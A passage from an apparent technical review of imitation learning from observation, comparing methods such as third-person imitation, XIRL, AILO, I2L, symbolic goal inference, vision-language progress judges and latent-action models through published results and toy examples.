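3. Update F, D and C on the mixture.
4. Run the policy again and reward each pair of the learner's frames with D.
5. Update the policy with TRPO, and return to step 1.

### Why the method needs recordings of failures

The failures used in the second step are an extra requirement, because ordinary imitation from observation uses only good demonstrations. Stadie and colleagues explain that the failures provide enough signal to separate expert from non-expert behaviour.

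A simplified case shows what goes wrong without them. At the start of training, the demonstrator always succeeds and the learner always fails. Every frame that shows success then comes from the demonstrator's camera, and every other frame comes from the learner's. The behaviour label and the camera label are the same label, so a feature that reveals success also reveals the camera, and no value of λ makes F keep one and drop the other. (Motion can partly escape this problem, because D sees two frames and C only one.)

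Now suppose that half of the frames from the demonstrator's side show success and half show failure, and that the mixture contains equally many frames from each side. F can either keep or drop the information about whether a frame shows success. Keeping it reduces D's loss, but it may also reduce C's loss, which F is supposed to keep high.

| Learner's frames that show success | Reduction in L_behaviour | Reduction in L_camera | F keeps the fact if |
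|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.56 | 0.22 | λ is below 2.6 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0 | always |
| 100% | 0.08 | 0.22 | λ is below 0.39 |

In the first row, success still reveals the camera, because only the demonstrator's side shows any. In the last row, failure reveals it. Whether an attempt succeeded reveals nothing about the camera only when both sides succeed equally often. With λ = 1, F would keep this information early in training and drop it once the learner had mastered the task, which would leave D unable to tell success from failure. Real networks change gradually and encode many facts at once, so the thresholds should not be taken literally. But the conflict remains, because features that don't reveal the camera also cannot contain anything that is more common on one side than on the other, and at first that includes success.

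Stadie and colleagues found that when λ was too low, learning was slower and the features still revealed the camera viewpoint. When λ was too high, training destroyed information so quickly that the learner could not recover an accurate reward.

Later methods try to be more selective in removing information about the camera. Burnwal and colleagues write that the original method depends on simple tasks and small differences between the two sides. They describe a successor by Cetin and Celiktutan that also records random behaviour on both sides and requires the features of these recordings to contain almost no information about the camera. In the simplified case, this would remove the conflict, since random behaviour should succeed about equally often in front of either camera. They also cite Choi and others, who found that ignoring differences between the two sides loses relevant information,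 and therefore keep information about both the side and the behaviour.

The choice of failures can also affect whether D rewards the route or the outcome. If the failed recordings show a person wandering at random, the successful ones differ both in following the left side of the wall and in ending at the door, and D can use either difference. If the failures also follow the left side but stop short of the door, the only difference is whether the person reaches it. Stadie and colleagues took their failures from a non-expert and did not compare different kinds of failure.

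### The 2017 tests of third-person imitation

Stadie and colleagues tested their method on three tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, using 50-by-50-pixel images. In the first, a point had to move to a target in a plane. In the second, an arm with two joints had to reach for a target. In both tasks, the demonstrator's and learner's cameras were about 40 degrees apart, and their targets had different colours. Their arms also differed in length in the second task. In the third task, balancing a pendulum, only the colour of the pole differed.

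After an unstable start, the learner developed reasonable policies in all three tasks, averaged over five trials. It did somewhat worse than GAIL trained on demonstrations from the learner's own viewpoint, whose performance Stadie and colleagues regard as an upper bound. The final reward for the point declined roughly linearly as the angle between the cameras grew, while the results for the arm were more erratic.

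Stadie and colleagues did not change the camera angle in the pendulum task because their method failed when they tried it. They attribute the failure to the lack of a target, which left the camera-independent features with too little information. A point close to its target looks close to it from many angles. A pendulum has no such landmark, and the tilt of the pole in the picture, which shows whether it is upright, may also depend on the camera angle.

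The pendulum test was fairer than many in one respect. Its episodes ran for a fixed time even if the pole fell, so the learner could not collect more reward by making them last longer.

The arm experiment comes closest to testing goal recovery. A learner that repeated the demonstrator's joint movements with an arm of a different length would miss the target, so the learner that succeeded must have matched something else. It could still have matched a recorded state, such as a picture of the arm's tip next to the target. Because the camera, colour and arm length changed together, the result does not show how well the method copes with a change of body alone.

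### Translating the demonstration into the learner's view

A program can predict what the demonstration would have looked like to the learner, instead of removing the viewpoint from the images. Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2017) call this context translation in *Imitation from Observation*. The context includes the camera, the background and the positions of objects.

They train their model on pairs of videos of the same task in different contexts. It receives frame t of one video and the first frame of the other, and predicts frame t of the other. The first frame shows where the camera and the objects are, so nobody has to label the contexts. Training reduces the error of this prediction and two other errors. Reducing one ensures that the model can reconstruct an image from its encoding. Reducing the other ensures that a translated frame has nearly the same encoding as a real frame from that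 context, since the distance between the two would otherwise mean little.

The learner then looks at its own surroundings, translates all the demonstrations into its own view and averages them. Its reward at step t is

R(oₜ) = −‖z(oₜ) − ẑₜ‖² − w · ‖oₜ − ôₜ‖²

where z(oₜ) is the encoding of what the learner sees, ẑₜ is the average translated encoding, ôₜ is the average translated image and w is a small weight. The image term is a safeguard. The encoder has only seen competent behaviour, so it tends to make an untrained learner's clumsy behaviour look more expert than it is.

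Liu and colleagues compared methods on four simulated tasks: reaching, pushing, sweeping and striking a ball. They measured how close the hand or object ended up to the goal over ten random arrangements per task. Context translation learned all four tasks, while third-person imitation learning and GAIL had a success rate of 0%. This is strong evidence that third-person imitation learning did not extend to these tasks, though it was built for two contexts and these demonstrations came from many. Context translation needed a lot of data, from 894 videos for sweeping to 4,500 for pushing. Only the sweeping task varied the viewpoint, and the others varied colours, distracting objects or goal positions.

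On a real robot arm, 60 to 135 human videos per task were enough to train the model. The camera and the positions of objects varied, but the human and the robot held the same tool. Liu and colleagues cropped the videos around the tool to avoid differences between a human and a robot arm. In the hardest task, the robot ladled an average of 66% of the almonds into a pan. A robot that only tried to reach the demonstrated final joint angles generally failed, because it could turn the spoon on the way and spill the almonds. The outcome alone would have been a poor target for this task, since the spoon has to stay upright until it is over the pan.

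The learner did adapt to goals in new positions, which goes beyond replaying a single recording. The training videos showed demonstrators moving to many goal positions, so the model could predict what they would do for a new one. It could predict a path around a crate visible in the first frame only if the training videos also showed people walking around crates. If the crate appeared after the first frame, the translated demonstration would go straight through it.

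### Learning what two cameras have in common

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, use two cameras that film the same event at the same time. One person performs a task in view of a smartphone while another moves a second phone around freely. A network then learns an encoding, e, that satisfies

‖e(a) − e(p)‖² + m < ‖e(a) − e(n)‖²

Here a and p are frames from the two cameras at the same moment, n is a frame from another moment of the same sequence, and m is a margin, set to 0.2. The network must give a and p similar encodings even though they often look very different, and must give a and n different encodings even though they can look almost identical. It therefore has to ignore the camera's viewpoint and encode what changes over time, such as the tilt of a cup.

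After this training, the robot needs only a single video of the task from one camera. Its reward depends on d, the distance between the encoding of its own image and that of the demonstrator's frame at the same step:

R = −a₁ · d² − a₂ · √(c + d²)

where a₁, a₂ and c are positive constants. The first term pulls strongly when the robot is far from the demonstration, and the second makes it more precise when it is close.

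In the main experiment, a robot arm learned to pour beads after seeing one video of a person pouring liquid. The encoding came from about an hour of footage, a third of which showed robot arms handling cups. After ten rounds of ten attempts each, the robot poured consistently, as measured by the weight of beads in the cup. The robot did not learn the task with encodings trained on one camera at a time. In a simulation, another robot learned to move plates between dish racks, also in ten rounds.

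Sermanet and colleagues also tested what such an encoding contains by labelling frames from 30 pouring videos and checking whether frames with similar encodings had the same labels. The error for whether the hand touches the container was 7.8% with training on two cameras and 12.6% with training on one. The error for whether the cup contains liquid was 31.5% with two cameras and 31.9% with one, compared with about 48% for random guessing. The second camera therefore helped with hand contact but hardly at all with the result of pouring. Another version of the training loss reduced the liquid error to 27.7%, still far above the error for hand contact. Some of the training videos used opaque cups, which hide the liquid from both cameras.

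### Tracking a recording past a crate

Both context translation and time-contrastive networks reward the learner for resembling the demonstrator at each moment. This matters when the demonstrator's route is blocked, as in the ring of ten cells with the crate between L3 and G. The demonstrator went left to G in four steps and stayed there until step 20, but the learner's detour takes six. Suppose the encoding is perfect, so that the distance between two images is the number of steps between their cells, ignoring the crate, whichever cameras took them. At each step, the learner's penalty is the square of the distance between its image and the demonstrator's.

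A learner that waits at L3 matches the recording exactly for three steps and is then one cell away from it for 17 steps, so its total penalty is 17. A learner that goes right is two cells away from the demonstrator after one step, four cells away after two and three steps, then two cells, one cell and none. Its penalty is 4 + 16 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 41. Waiting at the crate has the lower penalty, so even a learner with perfect vision and plenty of practice would never reach G.

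The result changes if later frames count for more. For the simulated striking task and for pushing with the real robot, Liu and colleagues weighted the distances by a factor that grew quadratically over time. If the penalty at step t is multiplied by t², the total is 2,856 for waiting and 301 for going right, so the learner goes around to G. But the designers chose this weighting, and the system did not infer it from the video. The weighting assumes that the end of a recording matters most, which is correct for someone walking to a door but wrong for a guard on patrol.

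Adversarial methods such as GAIfO reward the recorded transitions regardless of when the agent makes them, so a camera-independent version would give the agent no incentive to take the detour either.

### When the learner chooses its viewpoint

A robot with a movable camera can look for a view that shows what it needs. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Klein, Weinberger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that watches a person chop vegetables. A side view shows how the knife moves, and a front view shows where the fingers are.

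Their first theorem covers rewards that are a weighted sum of features, such as the knife's height and the position of a finger, and views that each show some linear combination of these features. If the learner matches the demonstrator closely in every view, the difference in return is less than

ε / σ + ρ · Δ

where ε is the permitted mismatch. The number σ is small if the views together show some feature only faintly, so that a small mismatch in the pictures can hide a large one in reality. The number ρ measures how much of the reward depends on features that no view shows, and Δ is the largest difference in features between any two policies. If the views together show everything, an exact match guarantees the demonstrator's return.

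The second theorem shows that this guarantee does not extend to other rewards, even if the views together contain all the information. Suppose a machine runs only when two switches are both on, and each switch is visible to only one camera. The demonstrator has both switches on half of the time and both off the other half. A learner that keeps exactly one switch on, alternating between them in the same rhythm, looks identical to the demonstrator from either camera, but its machine never runs. Klein and colleagues show that the learner can succeed if, for each part of the reward, at least one view shows all the features that have to occur together.

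The method trains either a discriminator for each view or one discriminator that adapts to the view, and a selection rule chooses which view to use next. One such rule gives a higher score to views in which the learner still looks less like the demonstrator, with a bonus for rarely used views. The experiments used 20 trials per setting on a point and a two-jointed arm. When only one of six views of the arm was informative, choosing views at random failed and choosing them by how much their features differed worked best, but no rule was best for both tasks.

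The method avoids mismatched viewpoints by filming the demonstrator and the learner from the same chosen view. A robot would need an outside camera that could record its attempts from that view.

### Recognising a motion is not recovering its goal

Even if an encoding recovered the exact state from any image, the learner would still be unable to tell which of several rewards explained the behaviour, just as when it learns from recorded states. Better vision helps the learner recognise the same motion in a different image, but not identify which goal produced it.

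The experiments changed a lot about the pictures and sometimes also the body or the objects:

| Experiment | What differed from the demonstration | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Stadie and colleagues, point and arm | Camera angle, target colour, and the arm's length | True reward |
| Chaudhury and colleagues, shaking camera | Small random crops | True reward |
| Liu and colleagues, simulation | Objects, colours or goal positions, and the viewpoint in sweeping | Final distance to the goal |
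| Liu and colleagues, real robot | Camera, object positions, and a robot instead of a person | Task success |
| Sermanet and colleagues, pouring | Camera, a robot instead of a person, and beads instead of liquid | Weight of beads in the cup |
| Klein and colleagues, point and arm | Nothing, since both agents appeared in the chosen view | True reward |

Measuring the beads in the cup or the distance to the goal is better than measuring similarity to the video, because it shows whether the robot achieved the outcome. But in these experiments, the researchers never blocked the demonstrated route to check whether the learner would find another one.

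Even a learner that went around the crate might do so because of where the cameras stood, without having learned that the demonstrator wanted to reach the door. Suppose one camera faces the wall from the front and the other from behind. The left-hand route then appears on the left in one picture and on the right in the other. A feature extractor that has to remove any sign of which camera was used might therefore drop the difference between left and right. The learner would then get the same reward for going either way around the wall, and with a crate on the left it would go right and reach the door. Videos of people reaching the door by different routes would give the learner a better reason to ignore the route, even if they all came from one camera.

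## When the learner cannot reproduce the demonstrated motion

A slow robot can't keep up with a fast one, even with a perfect view of the demonstration. If the robot can't make the recorded steps, its designers have to decide whether it should keep the steps it can manage, the places the demonstrator visited, the order of events, or only the outcome.

Ordinary distribution matching can recover the goal by accident when the learner cannot reproduce the demonstrated motion. Suppose the demonstrator in the ring of ten cells moves two cells per step, from S to L2 and from L2 to G, and then stays at G, while the learner can move only one cell at a time. The only recorded transition the learner can make is staying at G. A perfect discriminator outputs 0 for everything the learner does on the way, so the learner earns a reward only for staying at G, whichever route it takes. This is in effect reward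 A, which sends the learner around the right side when a crate blocks the left.

But the learner gets no guidance until it first reaches G, and in a large building it might never get there by chance. If the recording stops on arrival, the learner can't make any of the recorded transitions, so its reward is always 0. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) gives the example of a demonstrator that crosses a grid diagonally and a learner that can only move horizontally and vertically. The learner could visit every cell the demonstrator visited without reproducing any of the demonstrator's steps, so a good enough discriminator would give it no useful reward.

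Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, measured how differences in physics between demonstrator and learner affect imitation in simulated robots. GAIfO scored 5,082 on Half-Cheetah when both had the same physics. It scored 1,518 when gravity was halved for the learner, and −234 when the learner's body was twice as dense.

### Keeping the steps the robot can follow

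The most literal solution is to copy the parts of the recording the robot can reproduce and discard the rest. EF-GAIfO does this by giving infeasible transitions a low weight. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, also tell the demonstrators which of their movements the robot could not follow.

Their demonstrators moved a hand-held gripper, and a motion-capture system recorded its position and orientation as six numbers. The robot had earlier practised random movements to train two models. As in BCO, an inverse dynamics model infers the missing commands. A forward model then predicts where each command would actually take the robot. For each of the six numbers, the feasibility of the step is

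exp(−|predicted − recorded| / σ)

where σ sets the tolerance. The step's overall feasibility is the average of the six values. Training left out steps below 0.7 and whole demonstrations with at least ten such steps in a row.

The average feasibility can be high even when the robot cannot make the movement. If a hand moves 10 cm along one axis, the robot manages 6 cm and σ is 4 cm, the feasibility along that axis is exp(−1) = 0.37. If the other five values are 1, the average is 0.90. Even if the value along that axis were 0, the average would be 0.83, and the step would stay in the training data.

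Fifteen people demonstrated two tasks, first without feedback and then with a coloured display of their finished motion, a handle that vibrated during infeasible movements, or both. In the first task, the robot had to insert a peg into a vial without touching an obstacle. It succeeded in 0% of trials when trained on unfiltered demonstrations made without feedback, and in 90% when trained on filtered demonstrations made with both kinds of feedback. In the second task, tracing a circle, the rates were 26.7% and 88%.

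Most of this improvement came from the demonstrators. The success rates with both kinds of feedback were:

| Demonstrations used | Peg, filtered | Peg, unfiltered | Circle, filtered | Circle, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 76% | 32% | 64% | 36% |
| All | 90% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Filtering helped while people were still learning what the robot could do, but it made almost no difference when all the demonstrations were used. Some of the improvement may also be due to practice, since everyone did the session without feedback first. Only the filtering would apply to existing videos, because the people in them can't slow down for the robot.

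The learned policy could not take a new route around an obstacle because its only input was the pose of the robot's gripper. In the circle task, success meant staying within 30 mm of the demonstrated motion.

### Taking the nearest possible step

Gangwani and colleagues' method, AILO, handles steps the learner cannot reproduce by training an additional policy called the advisor. For each recorded state, the advisor picks an action that takes the learner as close as possible to the demonstrator's next state. The learner then matches the advisor's state-action occupancy, μ^E(s) · π_advisor(a|s). Because the learner can carry out the advisor's actions, the discriminator no longer compares two different bodies.

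The method measures closeness to the recording by training a network on the recorded transitions to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The first network learns to match the second only near those transitions, so a large error indicates that a transition is unlike the recording. The advisor's reward is exp(−λ · error²), which is close to 1 near the recording and falls towards 0 further away.

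When the demonstrator in the ring is fast, the advisor moves from S to L1 and from L2 to L3. The advisor has no training at L1 or L3 because the demonstrator skipped these cells. The learner learns how to act there because adversarial training rewards it for returning to a recorded state.

In the experiments, the learner had twice the demonstrator's mass, half its gravity or twice its joint friction. Relative to the demonstrator's score under its own physics, AILO scored 57 to 82% on Half-Cheetah, 50 to 81% on Walker and 67 to 84% on Hopper. A heavier robot may be unable to run as fast however well it imitates, so these figures reflect physical limits as well as failures of imitation. GAIfO learned nothing useful on the heavy Walker. None of the methods made much progress with the four-legged ant in low gravity or with a heavy humanoid.

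The advisor considers only the next state. If a crate stands between L3 and G, the advisor still picks the step from S to L1, because that step is most like the demonstrator's. The measure of closeness also doesn't account for which part of a state matters, so a robot with a short arm could match the angle of the demonstrator's elbow and miss the cup.

### Learning from the robot's own best attempts

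Gangwani and Peng drop the individual steps and compare whole attempts by the states they visit. Their method, I2L, keeps a small store of the learner's best attempts and goes through these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its attempts.
2. Train a network to give high values to states that the demonstrator visits more often than the stored attempts do.
3. Score each attempt by its average value, and let a new attempt replace the worst stored one if it scores higher.
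4. Train the policy to imitate the stored attempts with AIRL, and return to step 1.

AIRL needs actions, which the recording lacks, but the stored attempts are the learner's own and include them. Each experiment used one recording of 1,000 states, and the scores are averages over eight runs:

| Robot | GAIfO, same gravity | I2L, same gravity | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
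| Half-Cheetah | 5,082 | 5,240 | 1,518 | 4,155 |
| Walker | 3,122 | 4,107 | 2,995 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 2,751 | 1,683 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 3,320 | 594 | 1,617 |

On Half-Cheetah and Ant, I2L and GAIfO scored about the same when the learner and demonstrator had equal gravity. When the learner had half the demonstrator's gravity, I2L scored more than two and a half times as high as GAIfO. This suggests that comparing whole attempts can help a lot when the learner can't match the demonstration's individual steps.

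Such a learner might even go around a crate. The network in the second step estimates the Wasserstein distance, the total shift that would turn the learner's visits into the recorded ones. In the earlier example of tracking a recording past a crate, the demonstrator moves one cell per step to G and stays there until step 20. The distance for waiting at L3 is again 17. A learner that goes right has five visits on the wrong side, and shifting them gives a distance of 13, so the detour counts as the better imitation. If the recording had stopped at step 10, the distance would still be 13 for the detour but only 7 for waiting. The learner's choice would therefore depend on how long the recording ran.

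### Rewarding progress through the task

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) rewards the learner for its progress on the task. In the main test, agents with four different bodies push three pieces of debris into a target zone in a simulated two-dimensional world. A long stick can sweep up all three at once, while a short stick or a gripper often has to move them one by one. The gripper's demonstrations took more than twice as long as the long stick's. All the videos start with scattered debris and end with all of it in the zone, even though neither the path nor the timing carries over from one body to another.

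XIRL trains an encoder that turns each image into a short list of numbers, its code. Training repeats these steps for pairs of videos:

1. Take frame t of one video and compare its code with every code in the other video.
2. Average the codes of the other video, giving each the weight exp(−‖difference‖²), divided by the sum of all the weights.
3. Compare this average with the codes of the first video in the same way, and calculate the average frame number, μ, to which it leads back.
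4. Adjust the encoder to reduce (μ − t)².

If every frame had the same code, a round trip from the first frame of a five-frame video would end at the middle frame, for an error of 2² = 4. The error is small only if the codes change in the same order in both videos. Nobody has to label the bodies or say which frames correspond.

This training doesn't strictly force the encoder to ignore the body. One number in the code could track progress and another could identify the body. The second would add the same amount to every distance between two videos, so it would cancel out in the weights. It would do little harm, because it would only shift each body's reward by a constant.

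The reward for a state is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where φ(s) is the code of the current image, g is the average code of the last frames of all the videos and κ is a scaling constant.

Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on three bodies and then trained a policy for the fourth, repeating this for each body in turn. XIRL's reward worked significantly better than the other learned rewards. The score measured the outcome, the share of the debris in the zone, so the gripper could not have earned it by moving like a stick. This is good evidence of goal recovery across bodies, although all the policies were trained in simulation, including one for a robot arm whose reward came from videos of people.

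A blocked route is harder. Suppose the code of each cell in the ring is as far from g as the cell is from G, again ignoring the crate. The reward is then −16 at S, −1 at L3 and −25 at R1, the first cell on the right. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to L3 and waiting there is worth −34.6 and going right is worth −61.2, so the learner waits. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth −125.9 and going right is worth −70.0. The learner then goes right despite the lower rewards at first, because waiting at L3 adds another −1 at every step. This example favors XIRL by assuming sensible codes for cells that no video showed.

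The videos show what the finished task looks like, but the designers chose to treat the last frame as the goal. This works only if the demonstrations succeed. If six out of ten videos ended with someone stuck at L3, the average goal would be closer to L3 than to G. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) addresses this problem using recordings of several bodies that don't always complete the task.

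A learner can also receive a progress reward for approaching the goal without reaching it. In one of XIRL's examples, a robot arm bumped into a drawer instead of opening it and still received partial reward for moving towards it. Zakka and colleagues regard the partial reward as useful guidance, which it is as long as opening the drawer eventually brings more reward.

### Pictures of the next subgoal

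A robot with a progress reward still needs a lot of practice to learn which movements earn it. In *Third-Person Visual Imitation Learning via Decoupled Hierarchical Controller*, Sharma, Pathak and Gupta (2019) avoid this by predicting what the robot should see next and training a separate controller to produce that view.

The first network, the goal generator, receives the robot's current image and two frames of the human video, taken ten steps (about two seconds) apart. It predicts a new robot image by applying the change between the human frames to the current image, so it doesn't have to turn a picture of a human arm into one of a robot arm. The second network, the controller, receives the current and predicted images and outputs angles for the 14 joints of the robot's two arms. The two networks alternate until the human video ends.

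Both learned from 8,260 pairs of demonstrations. In each pair, a person performed a task and someone also guided the robot's arms through it. Before training, Sharma and colleagues reduced every recording to 200 steps, so that a slow robot demonstration lined up roughly with a fast human one.

The robot then received a single video of a person handling objects it had not seen before. It came within 5 cm of the cup in 75% of trials and made the pouring motion there in 60%. A single network that mapped the human video directly to joint angles reached 20% and 8%. A pour counted if the robot made the motion near the cup, regardless of what ended up in it. Although trained only on pouring, the robot also placed objects in a box in 50% of trials, compared with 10% for the single network.

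Here the meaning of the human's movements came from the paired data, which showed the robot doing the same task. The controller can be used across tasks. In a separate test, its error on five new tasks was no larger than on the 15 it had trained on. The goal generator is task-specific, and Sharma and colleagues left a general one to future work.

The predicted pictures adapt to where the objects are, but they follow the human video frame by frame. If a crate stood where the person's hand had passed, the next picture would probably still show the robot's arm there, and the controller would have no other target. The video also keeps advancing when the robot falls behind, so the pictures might show a tilted cup before the robot reaches the place to pour.

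### Writing the goal in symbols

A robot that can plan needs only the goal from the video. In *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019) extract the goal as a list of conditions, such as "the bowl is on the stove". A planner then finds actions that achieve these conditions in the robot's own kitchen.

People also cause things they don't care about. Someone who wants to put a bowl on the stove may first have to move a box of crackers, and the box may end up in the storage area. It can then be hard to tell whether storing the box was part of the goal or the box was just in the way.

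Huang and colleagues compare how efficient the movement was for each purpose. The idea is the one Gergely and colleagues applied to infants, that people act rationally given their circumstances. Suppose the box moves from s to q. For each possible purpose g, the likelihood of this movement is proportional to

exp(−[C(s→q) + C*(q→g) − C*(s→g)])

where C is the cost of the observed path and C* is the cost of the cheapest possible path. The sum in the square brackets is the effort that the movement wasted if g was its purpose. A path-planning program finds the cheapest paths, treating the other objects as obstacles. The box is out of the way when it no longer overlaps the path that the bowl takes later.

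Suppose the storage area begins 10 cm from the box, but the box has to move 30 cm to make room for the bowl. The person moves it 30 cm in a straight line, which is 20 cm farther than storing it required. If each extra 10 cm divides the likelihood of a movement by e, the likelihoods of the movement under storing and making room are in the ratio exp(−2) to 1, or 0.14 to 1. If both purposes were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the person was making room is 88%. Now suppose that making room takes 10 cm, reaching the storage area takes 40 cm, and the person moves the box 40 cm. By the same calculation, the probability that the person was storing it is 95%.

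The program applies this test to each object the person moves. It also drops conditions that were only steps toward a later one. For example, if the person puts a bowl on the stove and then returns it to the table, the goal is the cooked food, not a bowl on the stove.

The researchers filmed 96 demonstrations in a mock kitchen, four for each of 24 tasks. In every task, an object blocked one step, and moving it to a new place was sometimes part of the goal. In the table, precision is the share of the listed conditions that belonged to the goal, and recall is the share of the goal's conditions that the method found.

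| How the method chose the conditions | Precision | Recall | Exactly the right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything true in the last frame | 31% | 98% | 0% |
| Everything the person brought about | 74% | 96% | 24% |
| Statistics from example videos | 76% | 94% | 26% |
| Efficiency, without "out of the way" as a purpose | 90% | 84% | 29% |
| Full method | 88% | 91% | 47% |

The paper's claim that its method improves the success rate by over 20% refers to the last column, where the method is 21 percentage points ahead of the best earlier approach. This success rate measures how often the method recognised the goal, not how often robots completed the task. The full method still got the goal wrong in more than half of cases. Such errors are serious when a planner is used, because a robot that mistakes the stored box for part of the goal will take extra steps to store one.

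The first row also shows a problem with methods that treat the end of a video as the goal. The last frame contained nearly everything the person wanted, but also many incidental details. XIRL reduces this problem by averaging over many videos, since those details are likely to differ between them.

When the inferred goal was right, the robot could choose its own way of reaching it. In one test, a person in the mock kitchen moved a sugar box out of the way and cooked some canned meat. The robot, in a real kitchen where the box was already out of the way, cooked the meat without moving the box. Skipping a step that the new situation makes unnecessary is clear evidence of goal recovery, though it comes from a demonstration of the system and not from a count of repeated trials.

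The designers contributed much of this success by writing the list of possible conditions, the actions and their effects, and by specifying which conditions could be goals. The method used the video only to select from this list. To recover a goal such as keeping the spoon upright or walking a patrol route, it would need conditions that someone had thought of in advance. The method also assumes that demonstrators try to make their purpose clear, which people who don't know they are demonstrating have no reason to do.

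### Vision-language models as judges

Ordinary language can express far more goals than a hand-written list. Researchers can prompt a vision-language model, a neural network trained on both images and text, to estimate how close a scene is to a goal stated in a sentence. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys this fast-growing use.

If the sentence is "reach the door", a reliable judge would reward reaching it from either side of the wall, and a learner with this reward could go around the crate. But the goal would then come from the sentence, not the recording. Some systems receive an example instead. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) says that GVL and ProgressLM infer progress from visual context or from reference demonstrations. With an example, the goal is ambiguous again because the example shows both a route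 and an outcome.

The judges are also unreliable across different robot bodies. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models on recordings of real robots with human-checked labels. The best was a fairly small model that the researchers had trained for this task, and it outperformed much larger general models. The accuracy of the leading general models varied widely with the robot's body and the scene. A learner with an unfamiliar body could therefore get its reward from a judge that performs badly on that body. Even small errors in the reward affected how well policies learned, and more accurate judges led to better policies, both in simulation and on a real robot.

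It is also unclear how much of the recent improvement comes from better ways of learning what counts as progress. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) compares several training objectives using the same pretrained model, data and test environments, and concludes that differences in data and model design could explain much of the apparent improvement.

Many judges learn from labels based on time, and Wang and colleagues warn that this can confuse elapsed time with progress. If a person waits for ten seconds and then takes ten seconds to walk to the door, a time-based label marks the task as half done before their first step. The label also keeps rising when a robot drops what it is holding.

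Wang and colleagues therefore had 3,156 robot recordings of two tasks, handling parcels and storing medicine bottles, labeled by hand with the stages of each task and the frames that show mistakes. In their training labels, progress falls during a mistake and rises again afterwards. Their model, REMORA, gives a probability for each level of progress instead of a single number. If a picture could equally well show 20% or 80% progress, the average would be 50%, which is wrong either way. REMORA instead picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate. Its estimates were more accurate than those of SARM, an earlier method that also uses stage labels.

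All the recordings end in success, so they include mistakes that a robot recovered from but no failed tasks. The parcel recordings contain only 461 frames of mistakes, about 15 seconds. The designers also fixed in advance how much of the task each stage counts for. If a robot reached the same result through different stages, REMORA would have no correct score to predict.

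## Latent actions and video prediction from large video collections

There is too much internet video for people to label the stages of each task by hand, as they can with a few thousand robot recordings. Two approaches learn by predicting frames, so they need neither these labels nor the discriminator used in adversarial imitation. A latent-action model learns a substitute for the missing actions through this prediction, and a policy then imitates the substitute. A video planner generates a video of someone doing the task, and the agent looks for actions that make the real scene follow it.

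### Substitutes for the missing actions

*Segment to Focus* (2026) describes the usual three stages of latent-action learning:

1. An encoder turns two frames, oₜ and oₜ₊ₖ, into a short code, z. A decoder receives oₜ and z and predicts oₜ₊ₖ. Training reduces the prediction error, ‖ôₜ₊ₖ − oₜ₊ₖ‖².
2. The encoder assigns a code to every transition in the videos. A policy learns to predict this code from oₜ alone, since a robot that has to act doesn't have the next frame yet.
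3. A small set of recordings with motor commands trains another decoder, which turns codes into commands.

The code has to be small, or the encoder could copy the whole second frame into it. In the ring of ten cells, three values are enough. If the video shows the ring from above, the current picture and a code for "clockwise", "anticlockwise" or "no movement" determine the next picture. Three labelled steps, one of each kind, would then be enough to match each code to a command.

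The policy learns which code the demonstrator's behaviour produces in each cell. After watching walks along the left side, it outputs the code for a step towards G at L3, and would still do so if a crate were in the way. It has no reward from which to work out another route. Latent-action learning is behaviour cloning with inferred action labels, so perfect codes would only make it as good as behaviour cloning with real action labels.

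### ELA and its labelled demonstrations

The first stage is trained without regard to the other two, so a code can describe the change between two frames well and still be hard to predict from the first frame or hard to turn into a command. In *ELA*, Hsu and Stone (2026) therefore train the encoder, the policy and the command decoder together.

Training on the sum of all the losses fails, because the policy's task is easiest when every transition has the same code. ELA instead alternates between updating the encoder and updating the policy, keeping the other fixed each time. In both steps, an extra loss pulls the policy's internal features towards those of DINOv3, a pretrained image network. On a subset of the real-robot tasks, the success rate was 83% with this loss and 45% without it.

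Hsu and Stone tested ELA on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tabletop tasks in simulation. Each task had 50 robot demonstrations, only some of which included actions. They added ELA to two existing methods, a diffusion policy and a unified world model. The diffusion policy generates commands by gradually removing noise, and can learn only from the demonstrations that include actions. The unified world model also predicts video, so it can use all 50.

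| Labelled demonstrations per task | Diffusion policy | With ELA | Unified world model | With ELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 54% | 19% | 59% |
| 10 | 42% | 59% | 38% | 74% |
| 20 | 55% | 62% | 65% | 75% |

The unified world model is the fairer comparison because it had the same videos with and without ELA, so its improvement must come from how ELA uses them. The diffusion policy also got more data with ELA.

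Tests on a real robot arm covered five tasks, each with 10 labelled robot demonstrations and 40 videos of people. ELA raised the average success rate from 48% to 70%, with 20 trials per task. It did not help with opening an oven door, where the rate was 35% without it and 30% with it. Three published latent-action models, each trained on over a million recordings, reached only 8 to 27% when Hsu and Stone used their encoders unchanged. Training on a large video collection therefore does not guarantee useful codes.

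ELA leaves the gripper out of its codes because opening or closing it changes few pixels. A separate part of the policy learns gripper commands from the labelled demonstrations alone. The human videos can help the arm reach a bag of food, but the robot does not learn from them when to grasp it.

The policy receives only images, with no instruction or goal image. The researchers set the goal by fine-tuning the policy on one task at a time. Objects started in random positions, so the robot adapted its movements to new layouts, but each policy did only the task in its demonstrations. The results show better motor skill from fewer labels.

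### Codes that record the camera

The encoder is trained to keep any information that helps predict the second frame, whatever caused the change. Suppose that a hand's movement and a shaking camera change the picture in separate ways, with variances of 1 and 4, and that the code is a single number. If the code records the hand's movement, the decoder cannot predict the shaking, and the average squared error is 4. If it records the shaking, the error is only 1, so training favours a code for the camera's movement.

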